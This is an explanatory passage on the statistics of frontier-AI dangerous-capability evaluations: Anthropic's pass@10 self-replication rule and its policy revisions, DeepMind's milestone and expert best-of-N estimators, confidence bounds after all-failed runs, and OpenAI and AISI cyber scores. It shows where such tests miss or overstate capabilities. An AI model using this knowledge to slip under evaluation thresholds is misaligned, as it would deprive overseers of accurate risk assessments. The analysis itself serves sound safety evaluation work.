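Anthropic set the threshold as low as one success in ten because it expected that a model passing a task 10% of the time could "likely be easily improved" to a much higher rate. The ASL-3 definition also covered whatever a model could do after further training that cost less than 1% of the original training. Someone who stole the model could do that extra training, so its success rate when tested mattered less than what it could do after a little more work.

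The policy gives no evidence for this expectation, although the gains in dependability that Milletarì and Kundu saw from extra training are consistent with it. Their results on business tasks may not carry over to tasks that take an expert a full working day. A model that completed one of these longer tasks by a lucky guess might improve much less easily.

A low bar also makes sense because a false alarm would do less harm than a miss. After an alarm, Anthropic would pause training unless the ASL-3 security measures were already in place, and then investigate. If it found the test too cautious, it could write new tests, update the policy and carry on. With a miss, Anthropic would keep training a model that might be worth stealing, without the security to protect it.

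Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. It wanted a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected a model to become dangerous, so that a model couldn't pass that level between tests. The 50% requirement was meant to help provide this "safety buffer". The policy has no data on how much effective compute separates a model that passes three of these tasks from one that could really replicate itself, and nobody had shown that the rule achieved the sixfold buffer.

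### How often the alarm would go off

The rule's behavior is easy to calculate if the model has the same success rate on all five tasks. Let q be the chance of passing a task, which is the pass@10 for that success rate. The chance of passing at least three tasks is then

10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

The terms are the probabilities of passing exactly three, four and five tasks. At a success rate of 10%, q is 0.651 and the sum is 0.336 + 0.314 + 0.117 = 0.767. The last column of the table shows the result if the model had only one attempt at each task.

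| Success rate on each task | Chance of passing one task in ten attempts | Chance of an alarm | Chance of an alarm with one attempt per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% | under 0.01% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% | 0.1% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% | 0.9% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% | 6% |
| 50% | 99.9% | above 99.9% | 50% |

Allowing ten attempts per task makes the test much more sensitive. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts nearly always reaches the threshold under Anthropic's rule, but with one attempt per task it would do so only 6% of the time. Evaluators worried that a model could soon be improved would therefore want ten attempts.

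The rule is still unreliable near the 10% success rate that Anthropic gave as its reason for the criterion. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on every task would trigger the rule 77% of the time, and a model with a 5% rate would trigger it 32% of the time. The 10% model is therefore only 2.4 times as likely to trigger the rule as the 5% model, so the rule distinguishes them poorly.

Repeating the test makes misses rarer and false alarms more common. Anthropic planned to test every three months and after each fourfold increase in compute. If the model stayed the same and the rounds were independent, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would go undetected in two consecutive rounds about 5% of the time. But over four rounds, a model with a 5% success rate would set off at least one alarm 79% of the time, and one with a 2% success rate would do so 17% of the time.

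The assumption that every task has the same success rate also matters. A model that always solves two of the five tasks and never solves the other three succeeds in 20 of 50 attempts but can never set off the alarm. A model that succeeds in only 3 of 50 attempts sets it off if those successes are on three different tasks. If the first model had a 5% success rate on each of its three weak tasks, it would set off the alarm 79% of the time, because it would need only one success in those thirty attempts.

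With only five tasks, one faulty task matters a lot. If a fault in the test environment made one task impossible, a model that succeeds on 10% of attempts at the others would have to pass three of those four, and its chance of reaching the threshold would drop from 77% to 57%. This is a good reason to read the transcripts, since the pass count doesn't show whether the model or the environment caused a failure.

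For cyber capabilities, Anthropic combined a similar count with expert judgment. The Claude 3 rule required at least one success in five attempts in at least two of six classes of expert-level tasks. Security researchers also had to agree that the successful transcripts showed real expertise. If each class contained one task and every task had the same success rate, a model would meet the count requirement 78% of the time at a 10% success rate and 11% of the time at 2%. The count is therefore about as sensitive as the autonomy rule at 10%, but it gives more than twice as many false alarms at 2%.

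Claude 3 Opus scored 30% on one of these cyber tasks. The experts read the transcripts and weren't worried, because the model had needed substantial hints. Experts can filter out false alarms this way, but they can't find a success that didn't occur in the five attempts.

### The threshold or a buffer below it

In May 2024, Anthropic published a separate evaluations report on Claude 3 that called the autonomy rule a "yellow line", meaning a score above which the company could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. The capability was the "red line". *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a forum post from October 2024, objected that the 2023 policy had made the same score the actual threshold for ASL-3. On that reading, Anthropic had downgraded a binding threshold to a warning without formally changing its policy.

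The critic had some basis in the policy's main text, which describes early signs of self-replication "as defined by 50% aggregate success rate on the tasks listed" in an appendix. But the appendix calls the tests "warning sign evaluations", connects the 50% to the safety buffer, and describes the five tasks as examples and placeholders. The response procedure also allows for the possibility that a test was "overly conservative", which would make little sense if a 50% success rate counted by definition as early signs of self-replication.

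An Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied under the post that "yellow line" was only a difference in terminology. Another commenter reread the text and mostly agreed. In this commenter's view, the policy had set its threshold on the whole class of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours and are steps towards replication, and the five tasks were a sample from that class.

The same commenter pointed out that this reading created a different problem. If the five tasks are a fair sample of the class that defines the danger, a score of 50% on them isn't clearly below a threshold of 50% on the class. The sample is also so small that a model that would pass 60% of all such tasks would pass two or fewer of a random five about 32% of the time, and so would not trigger the alarm.

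The commenter suggested that the one-in-ten criterion might have made the rule cautious. This is true if the red line means succeeding dependably, since a model would usually meet the criterion long before it reached a 50% success rate on each task. If one success in ten was also enough for the red line, there is little buffer between the two.

The critic then withdrew the accusation, saying that the policy was ambiguous and hadn't really committed Anthropic to what the post claimed. Anthropic had acknowledged "an ambiguity in the previous policy" about whether it needed to update the policy when it changed the placeholder tasks. The disagreement had no practical effect because Claude 3 never crossed the threshold. If a model had crossed it, Anthropic would have had to classify that model as ASL-3 automatically under the critic's original reading, but could have investigated and decided against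 it under the other.

### What replaced the rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect on October 15, replaced the count of passed tasks with thresholds described in words. A model would reach the closest replacement, a threshold for AI research and development, by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or by dramatically speeding up AI progress. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the detailed definition, which equates dramatic acceleration with about a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute in one year, or roughly two years of progress at the 2018 to 2024 average of about 35-fold a year.

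The 2024 policy kept tasks of two to eight hours as a checkpoint before that threshold, but they were now software engineering tasks. If a model couldn't do a wide range of them on its own, Anthropic would consider the research threshold ruled out. If it could, Anthropic would test for the full threshold and aimed to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly in place. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would have paused training if a model triggered an alarm on tasks of this length and the security measures weren't ready. The 2024 policy no longer set a separate threshold for autonomous replication and mentioned it only as a capability that might deserve similar attention.

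Under the new policy, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, or else act as though the model had reached it. This is better than relying on five tasks, since a reviewer can consider the transcripts and the quality of the elicitation. But it also leaves more room for judgment, and an outsider can't work out in advance how often the policy would raise an alarm. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticizes the new version as vaguer, though the old one wasn't very precise either.

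When Anthropic revised the policy, it admitted that some of its earlier evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, which means generating several answers and keeping the best. The May 2024 report had already warned that better prompts, tools and training could improve Claude 3's capabilities "quite substantially". The employee who replied to the critic accepted that under-elicitation had been significant, but thought the model was so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to have pushed it past them.

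By May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the main question about autonomy was whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Anthropic tested Opus 4 against that threshold and concluded that it fell short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) reports that the company released Opus 4 under ASL-3 and Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. The policy also required ASL-3 for models that could significantly help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so the label doesn't imply that Opus 4 had reached an autonomy threshold. The same is true of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released under ASL-3 in 2026 after considering autonomy, weapons and cyber risks separately.

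Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, describes the research threshold as the ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic clarified this in version 3.1 because readers could take it to mean doubling either the overall rate of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. The difference is large, because the critic had calculated in 2024 that if computing power kept growing at its usual rate, every other source of progress would have to speed up 2.7 times to double the total.

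Claude Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the risk chapter in the model's system card, Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model crosses a particular threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. It publishes that assessment in regular Risk Reports, and version 3.4 of the policy (July 2026) includes provisions for external reviewers.

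The summary also reports that Mythos Preview had saturated the automated research tasks, scoring too high for them to be informative. Anthropic still concluded that the threat from automated research didn't apply to the model, but with less confidence than for earlier models. Running each task ten times wouldn't have helped, because a model that usually succeeds on its first attempt has a pass@10 close to 100%.

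## Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluation and tasks on which every attempt failed

Claude 3 Opus failed at least three of Anthropic's five tasks, and pass@10 is a poor guide to such failures. If an agent fails all ten attempts at a task, its estimated success rate and estimated pass@10 are both 0%, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26%.

The 26% comes from asking which success rates would make ten failures surprising. An agent with success rate p fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when

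p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 0.259

If the true success rate were above 25.9%, ten straight failures would happen less than one time in twenty. An evaluator who rules out those rates after ten failures has at most a 5% chance of ruling out the true one. Statisticians call 25.9% a one-sided 95% upper bound. The probability that the true rate is below 25.9% isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test. If every rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 24%.

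If all n attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n) for the success rate and 1 − 0.05^(10/n) for pass@10.

| Failures in a row | Upper bound on the success rate | Upper bound on pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

After ten failures, the true pass@10 could still be as high as 95%. An evaluator would need 44 failures in a row to bring that upper bound below 50%.

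Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a small trial suffers a side effect. The "rule of 3" puts the 95% upper bound on the side-effect rate at about 3/n, which is close for 100 patients but too high for ten, where it gives 30%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a note on such trials, gives a formula that also works at other confidence levels. At 97.5%, the level used in the rest of this section, the upper bound on the success rate after ten failed attempts is 31%.

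Showing that a success rate is below 1% takes about 300 failures. Anthropic allowed $1,000 per attempt in 2023, and at that rate 300 attempts at a single task could cost $300,000. Evaluators who want to make claims about rarer successes need a method that provides more information per run.

### Three estimates of a rare success

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind proposed ways to estimate an agent's success rate on tasks where every attempt failed. Some of their tasks tested skills relevant to self-proliferation, such as acquiring resources. In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) restated three of the estimates and tested two of them against known success rates.

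The simplest estimate uses end-to-end runs, in which the agent attempts the whole task from the start. If the agent succeeds in c of n runs, its estimated success rate is c/n. This estimate is correct on average, but an agent with a success rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 1,000 runs to produce one success.

The milestone method divides the task into steps that the agent must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator starts the agent at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones, and runs it several times from there. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the success rates:

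P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(last step, given the one before)

Testing each step separately makes much better use of a limited number of runs. Suppose a task has two steps and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its overall success rate is 1%. In 100 complete runs, the evaluator can expect about ten to reach the second step and one to succeed. With 100 runs at each step, the evaluator can expect about ten successes at each, and the standard error of the overall estimate falls from 1.0 percentage points to 0.43. Højmark and colleagues prove that the variance is never larger than with the same number of complete runs, provided every step is necessary to complete the task.

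On "Implement paper", one of Google DeepMind's four-step tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra each failed all ten runs at every step. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published upper bound on the probability that one complete trial succeeds was below 1 in 2,700. This Bayesian bound assumes that, before the test, every success rate from 0 to 100% was equally likely at each step, independently of the other steps. After the test, there was a 97.5% probability that the overall success rate was below the bound.

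If the agent had instead failed forty complete runs, the 97.5% upper bound would be 8.8%, or about 1 in 11. With the same number of shorter runs, the milestone method gives 1 in 2,700. It reaches this lower figure by assuming that the agent must pass all four steps in order and that the steps are separate obstacles.

Even an exact success rate would leave much of the risk uncertain. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, a later report under the company's safety framework, calls its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse "highly uncertain" because there is little historical data.

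The third method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where even the milestones produce no successes. Each time the agent has to act, the evaluator samples N possible continuations from the model and sorts them by the probability the model gives them. A human expert picks the first one that looks likely to make progress, and the agent carries on from there. The lower the expert has to go in the list, the more help the agent has received. If the expert picks number i, the help counts as log2(i(i + 1)) bits, and the estimated success rate is 2 to the power of minus the total number of bits. This is the same as multiplying one factor for each step:

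P(task) ≈ 1/(i₁(i₁ + 1)) × 1/(i₂(i₂ + 1)) × …

If the expert picks the first continuation twice and the third one once, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or about 2%. The infinite series 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on sums to 1, so these factors form a probability distribution over the expert's choice. They assume how likely the agent was to make that choice alone, without measuring it for the task.

### A test on ten tasks

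Højmark and colleagues tried both methods on tasks that the agents could sometimes solve, to compare the estimates with measured success rates. Several of the ten tasks were adapted from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The tasks involved running code, reading files and solving logic or mathematics problems, and had between two and eight milestones. In one, the agent had to get through a series of folders by solving a puzzle in each. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for some easier tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

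Each agent made 100 complete runs per task and 100 runs per milestone. For later milestones, the researchers started the agent from a randomly chosen run that had passed the previous milestone, not from a human-written solution. They graded the complete runs in two ways. The strict grading required the correct value at every milestone, in order, while the other required only a correct final answer.

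| Task | Milestones | Correct final answer | Correct at every milestone | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent script | 2 | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Debugging program | 2 | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Marathon pace | 2 | 25% | 20% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Collatz sequence | 3 | 76% | 72% | 66.6% | 13.8% |
| Secret Santa | 3 | 48% | 38% | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Scavenger hunt | 5 | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
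| Food sales | 2 | 95% | 73% | 76.9% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci square | 3 | 29% | 27% | 24.8% | 1.7% |
| Freon volume | 2 | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Double then double | 8 | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone method worked well under the strict grading. Only one of the ten tasks, the agent script, had a measured success rate outside the method's 97.5% interval. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates were above their intervals and none were below. The evidence is weaker for the marathon and Collatz tasks, because their rates were less than two percentage points above their intervals and the standard error with 100 runs is about four points. The rates for the scavenger hunt and the freon task were around 30 points above their intervals.

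Averaged over the ten tasks, the agents gave the correct final answer in 58% of runs and passed every milestone in 46%, while the milestone estimate was 44%. Most of the estimate's error therefore came from runs that reached the right answer without following the prescribed route, and little came from multiplying the step results.

The milestone method is biased toward underestimates because it estimates the probability of succeeding in one particular way and counts any other way as failure. An agent might complete the steps in a different order, for example by fixing the bugs in a large program as it finds them. Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which favored the method, and they expect the underestimates to be worse on complex real tasks.

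The test provides less evidence about the very rare successes for which Google DeepMind designed the method, because nine of the ten tasks had success rates of 25% or more. On the tenth, the agent script, the estimate was 0.1%, but the agent gave the correct final answer in 3 of 100 runs. The discrepancy is large, but it comes from a single task with three successes.

### Why expert help makes easy tasks look hard

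Expert best-of-N underestimated the success rate on all ten tasks, and its estimates had little relation to the real rates. In the task "double then double", the agent submits the number 1, doubles it, submits the result and so on. The agent solved this task in 96% of runs, but expert best-of-N estimated a success rate of 0.4%.

The cause is the factor 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 even when the expert picks the first continuation. If nearly every continuation would have worked, the factor for that step should be close to 1. If the expert accepts the first continuation at each of eight steps, the estimate is 1/2^8, or 0.4%, the table's figure for the task with eight milestones.

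Højmark and colleagues explain the error through importance sampling, a standard technique for estimating rare events. The evaluator samples from a process that produces the event more often, in this case the agent with an expert's help, and weights each sample to correct for this. The correct weight is the probability of a continuation when the agent works alone divided by its probability when the expert chooses. The weight 1/(i(i + 1)) does not equal this ratio.

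The size of the error depends on how hard the step is. Suppose each continuation has the same chance of being useful, and the sorting doesn't affect where the useful ones appear in the list. If 90% of continuations are useful, the factor averages only 47%. If half are useful, it averages 31%, and if 10% are useful, it averages 8.3%. The average is nearly right for hard steps, but the result from a few runs can easily be far from that average. With 10% of continuations useful, the typical choice is the seventh on the list, which gives a factor of 1.8%. The average reaches 8.3% only because the expert sometimes chooses the first or second.

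The researchers ran the expert method three times per task, with 16 continuations at each step. They left out failed runs because a success rate of zero would correspond to infinitely many bits. The estimated success rates were still too low, even though leaving out failures should have raised them.

A table converting bits to success rates cannot fix this. If a designer adds a trivial last step to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", the expert's help rises by at least one bit and the estimate falls by at least half, while the agent's real success rate hardly changes. With enough trivial steps, the easy task needs as many bits as a hard one, so any table would give both the same success rate. A better approach is for the expert to count the continuations that would make progress and use their share as the step's success rate. This still depends on the expert's judgment and takes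 even more reading.

Højmark and colleagues recommend looking to rare-event sampling, which physicists and engineers use to estimate small probabilities, such as the failure rate of a very reliable system. In one version, multilevel splitting, the evaluator starts many runs, copies the ones that get furthest, continues from the copies, and multiplies the shares of runs that pass each level. The milestone method is closely related to this technique.

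*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a form of multilevel splitting for rare language model behaviors. It uses the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, to measure progress toward a behavior, so nobody has to define steps in advance. The method returned an estimate of zero less often than earlier methods did. It was also often more accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, though for dangerous capabilities an underestimate would usually be worse.

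### From four steps to a whole task

Evaluators often test the component skills of a dangerous task because they can't safely or cheaply test the whole task. Pass@10 scores on the components don't determine how often an agent would complete the whole task, because that depends on what happens after a failure.

Suppose a task has four steps and the agent has a 6.7% chance of passing each step on a single attempt, which gives a pass@10 of 50% per step. If it must pass all four steps in a row, a trial succeeds with probability 0.067^4, or about 1 in 50,000, and the chance that at least one of ten trials succeeds is about 0.02%. If the agent instead gets ten attempts at each step and keeps its progress, it completes the task with probability 0.5^4, or about 6%, which is around 300 times as likely.

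The table gives the same calculation for other success rates.

| Success rate on each of four steps | One complete trial | Ten complete trials | Ten attempts at each step, with progress kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% | 0.002% | 0.02% | 6% |
| 25% | 0.4% | 4% | 79% |
| 50% | 6% | 48% | 99.6% |
| 90% | 66% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

An agent that succeeds at each step 25% of the time has a pass@10 of 94% per step. Someone who can save the agent's progress would probably get through the whole task, while someone who has to start again after each failure probably wouldn't, even with ten trials.

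The last two columns involve different amounts of work. At a 6.7% success rate per step, ten complete trials use only about 11 step attempts, since nearly all of them end at the first step, while ten attempts at each of four steps could use forty. With forty step attempts in both cases, the agent has a 0.07% chance of completing the task if each failure sends it back to the start, and a 28% chance if it keeps its progress and can divide the attempts between steps as needed. A limit of ten attempts per step reduces the 28% to 6% because attempts left over from one step can't be used on another.

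These products are accurate only if success on one step is independent of success on the others. If the component skills are related, as they may well be in a suite like the invented one with twenty families, the products are only a starting point.

### What forty failures allow

The same distinction matters when every test run fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call a record with no successes a "clean sheet". They ask how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make in deployment before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed a chosen limit. They apply this method to Google DeepMind's record for "Implement paper", which has ten failures at each of four steps.

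With a limit of 1% and 97.5% confidence, a record of no successes supports up to 169 step attempts if every failure erases all progress, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

The 169 follows from three short steps. Forty failures in a row have a probability of at least 2.5% only if the success rates are low enough. If the rates are equal, they can be at most 8.8%, the value for which (1 − p)^40 = 0.025. Unequal rates are also possible, but equal ones give the largest product, so an uninterrupted pass through the task succeeds with probability at most 0.088^4, or about 0.00006. When a failure erases everything, the agent needs four successes in a row, and among B attempts there are B − 3 places where such a run could begin. The chance of completing the task is therefore at most

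(B − 3) × 0.088^4

and this stays below 1% as long as B is no more than 169.

The count is slightly too cautious because some of the B − 3 places are impossible. A complete pass can begin only at the start of the process or right after a failure. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used a computer to check every combination of success rates compatible with the forty failures. They found that the risk stays below 1% for all combinations up to 185 attempts, but exceeds 1% for some at 186.

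If the agent keeps its progress between attempts, it needs only four successes across all of them. At a success rate of 8.8% per step, the probability of four or more successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and exceeds the 1% limit in eleven. If the agent instead had to start over on each attempt, the same forty failed runs would allow 17 times as many attempts within that limit.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also varied the size of the record. The limit is 1% and the confidence 97.5% throughout the table.

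| Steps in the task | Failures observed at each step | Attempts supported if a failure erases all progress | Attempts supported if the agent keeps its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| 4 | 10 | 169 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 | 40 | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 | 10 | 222,455 | 31 |

Increasing the number of observed failures per step from ten to forty multiplies the number of supported attempts by 219 when failures erase progress, but by less than four when they don't. For a four-step task with progress kept, the number of supported attempts is roughly the number of failures observed at each step, so an evaluator who wanted to cover a thousand attempts would need around a thousand failures at every step.

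To show that an agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing a four-step task over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed test runs if failures erase the agent's progress, and about 16 million if the agent keeps its progress.

The last row of the table depends heavily on how the evaluator divides the task. If failures erase progress, ten failures at each of six steps support an attempt count over a thousand times higher than ten failures at each of four. Part of that increase is justified, because the evaluator has made sixty runs instead of forty and six real obstacles are harder to pass than four. But if two of the six steps are the same obstacle under different names, counting both inflates the number.

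Many real tasks have save points after some steps but not others. At a success rate of 5% per step, a single step followed by a save point takes about 20 attempts, while a stretch of three steps without a save point takes around 8,000. An agent with 1,000 attempts would almost certainly get past the single step but probably not the three-step stretch. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when successes are rare and the number of attempts is large, the most efficient plan is to use nearly all the test runs on the long stretches, divided equally among their steps. Testing every step equally, as Google DeepMind did, is close to the best plan only if all the stretches remain hard to complete.

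For dangerous tasks on a computer that the user controls, the figure of 10 attempts seems more relevant than 169, because the user can save a copy of the machine after each successful step and return to it after a failure. Losing all progress is more plausible when the task involves someone else's system and a failed attempt leads the defender to close off the access already gained. The defender might also stop the agent from trying again, so there would be few attempts anyway.

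### Starting points that the agent did not reach

Both figures depend on the assumption that an agent's chance of passing a step in deployment is never higher than its chance from the starting point the evaluators prepared. The test runs don't check this assumption, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. They say it could fail if prepared starting points differ from those an agent reaches by itself.

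The error could be in either direction. A carefully prepared starting point might be cleaner than anything the agent would produce, which would make the test easier than reality and the bound too cautious. But an agent that has done the earlier steps itself may have notes, files and a working plan that suit how it works, so it may do better than it would from somebody else's solution.

In Højmark and colleagues' experiment, the starting point strongly affected the estimated success rate for the agent script task. Only seven of the task's 100 runs passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. Starting the second milestone from those solutions gave an overall estimate of 0.1%, while starting it from a human-written solution gave 4.3%. The measured rate under strict grading was 1%, or one success in 100 runs, so the first estimate looked too low and the second too high.

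The calculation also assumes that an agent can't take an alternative route or skip a step. The same assumption made the milestone method underestimate success on seven of the ten tasks, and it still applies when every attempt fails. If an agent can complete "Implement paper" without passing one of the four milestones, its failures at that milestone are not evidence that it can't complete the task.

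The agent's chance of success also must not rise as it goes along above the rates that the test runs allow. This must hold whatever has happened earlier in the deployment, which is a stronger condition than having the right success rate on average. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two steps. Suppose that in 10% of deployments something makes every attempt succeed, and that in the rest every attempt fails. An evaluator who tests each step in fresh deployments will find a 10% success rate on both, and multiplying them gives a 1% chance of completing both. The real chance is 10%, because an agent that passes the first step is certain to pass the second. A good initial plan or a helpful user might have this effect in practice, though probably not as strongly.

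Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues present their figures for "Implement paper" as a calculation that depends on its assumptions, not as a finding about the Gemini models, and they warn against treating such bounds as unconditional safety claims. An evaluator can test the assumptions on easier tasks by comparing estimates from prepared starting points with results from complete runs, as Højmark and colleagues did. On a task the agent has never completed, there are no successful runs to compare with.

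## Cyber evaluations with short challenges and with a 32-step network attack

Cyber evaluations are increasingly too easy for pass@10 to distinguish between models, whereas on some other tasks every attempt fails. Several recent models have succeeded at least once in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network, so they all get the same pass@10 score.

Much cyber testing uses smaller tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges. In these, an agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system that the evaluators have prepared, then submit the "flag", a piece of text hidden in the system, as proof. A program can check the flag instantly, so these challenges suit repeated attempts almost as well as the short coding problems for which Chen and colleagues defined pass@k.

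### OpenAI's pass@12

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a set of more than 100 public challenges at high school, collegiate and professional level. The evaluators ran 16 attempts at each challenge and reported pass@12. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) also reports pass@12 from 16 attempts, for a coding model released three months later.

If an agent attempts a challenge sixteen times, the estimator of Chen and colleagues gives a pass@12 of 75% for one success, 95% for two and 99% for three. A challenge that the agent solves only once therefore gets three-quarters of the credit of one it solves every time.

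OpenAI doesn't say whether it uses that estimator. Both cards describe pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is an attempt), which could mean two things. The evaluators may have tried several setups and kept the best batch of sixteen attempts, in which case the score is the highest of several noisy results and probably a little too high. Or they may have picked the best twelve attempts out of sixteen, which would make the score equal to pass@16. For a challenge with a 5% success rate per attempt, pass@16 is 56%, while pass@12 is 46%.

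### What changed between 27% and 76%

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported that capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The number of attempts doesn't explain the rise, since it was the same for both models.

The task set may have changed a little. The GPT-5 card covers all three levels, while the later card covers only professional challenges, so the 27% is presumably GPT-5's score at the professional level. The criteria for choosing challenges are nearly the same in both cards, but neither card lists the challenges, so an outsider can't check that the professional set stayed the same.

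The 27% and 76% scores both count success in any of twelve attempts, but the attempts behind the 76% could be much longer. A model's context window is the amount of text it can process at once. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was OpenAI's first model trained to work across several windows, through a process OpenAI calls compaction, and the evaluators let it use up to ten. OpenAI says the ability to handle long tasks is one of the main causes of the higher cyber scores.

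Of the 49-percentage-point improvement, 23 points came before compaction. *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max*, a review on the forum LessWrong, gives a score of 50% for GPT-5-Codex, a model released between the other two. The other 26 points could come from compaction, other training or both.

A test by the security company Irregular suggests that the longer attempts mattered a lot. OpenAI reports that Irregular ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Irregular's own challenges without making full use of compaction. The model solved 26 of 41 challenges and GPT-5 solved 29. Irregular judged the model's offensive abilities similar to GPT-5's or slightly weaker. Irregular's challenges differ from OpenAI's, so this doesn't show how the model would have scored on OpenAI's set without compaction.

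Even with identical tasks and budgets, you could not estimate precisely from these pass@12 scores how often a single attempt succeeds. Depending on how much the challenges vary in difficulty, the average success rate per attempt could be from 2.6% to 27% for GPT-5 and from 11% to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because these ranges overlap, the average could in principle have fallen from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

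It probably didn't, because scores also rose on CVE-Bench, which OpenAI reports as pass@1. CVE-Bench tests models on real weaknesses in web applications, and scores rose from 53% to 80%, according to the LessWrong review. OpenAI chose pass@1 there to measure consistency, partly because defenders may notice an attacker who needs many tries. It still judged the model too inconsistent to meet its "High" capability threshold, which is for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations.

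Irregular also changed its own budget, from 50 turns per challenge for GPT-5 to 1,000 for the later GPT-5.2. A turn is one exchange between the model and the test environment. The average success rates in Irregular's three categories were 35%, 49% and 51% for GPT-5 and 83%, 100% and 73% for GPT-5.2. Some of that increase may come from the extra turns or from differences in the challenges, though GPT-5.2 may well be much better.

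For GPT-5.2, Irregular also reported cost per success, which is the cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. This averaged between $3.70 and $12.90, depending on the category, for the challenges the model solved. The averages exclude unsolved challenges, which have no finite cost per success. Cost per success can be used to compare a model that needs ten cheap attempts with one that needs a single expensive attempt.

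### One success in thirty trials

OpenAI also tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes several steps. For the GPT-5 system card, it ran 30 trials per scenario and again used pass@12. In those tests, an earlier model, ChatGPT agent, solved one of the easier scenarios once in 30 trials, although it had failed all 16 trials in its own system card. These results are consistent, because a model that succeeds once in 30 trials on average would fail 16 in a row 58% of the time.

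One success in 30 attempts gives a pass@12 estimate of 40%, and two give 65%. GPT-5-thinking-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, solved the same scenario twice, so a single extra success raised the estimate by 25 percentage points.

By November, OpenAI had changed the rule for ranges. In the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI explains that a model now passes a scenario if it succeeds at least once in 16 trials. The published table shows only passes and fails, so readers can't distinguish a scenario solved once from one solved 16 times. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of eight scenarios and received a "partial" on a seventh. OpenAI notes that the partial success relied on an accidental fault in the setup, and the result became a fail after the company fixed it.

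OpenAI's 95% confidence intervals for pass@1 can also be too narrow when a pass rate is near 0% or 100%, as the company acknowledges. It calculates them by repeatedly resampling the recorded attempts at each problem. If all 16 attempts at a problem failed, every resample also contains 16 failures, so the problem adds nothing to the interval's width, even though its true success rate could be as high as 17% (the one-sided 95% upper bound).

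### Three, six and one in ten

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports average success rates on its capture-the-flag challenges, meaning the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges. OpenAI's 76% is not directly comparable, because it counts a challenge as solved if any of twelve attempts succeeds and because the challenges are different.

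AISI ran about ten attempts per task for models up to Claude 4 Opus and about five for newer ones. It later compared open and closed models on 70 tasks, with five attempts per task of up to 2.5 million tokens each. Five attempts are too few to estimate pass@10 without further assumptions.

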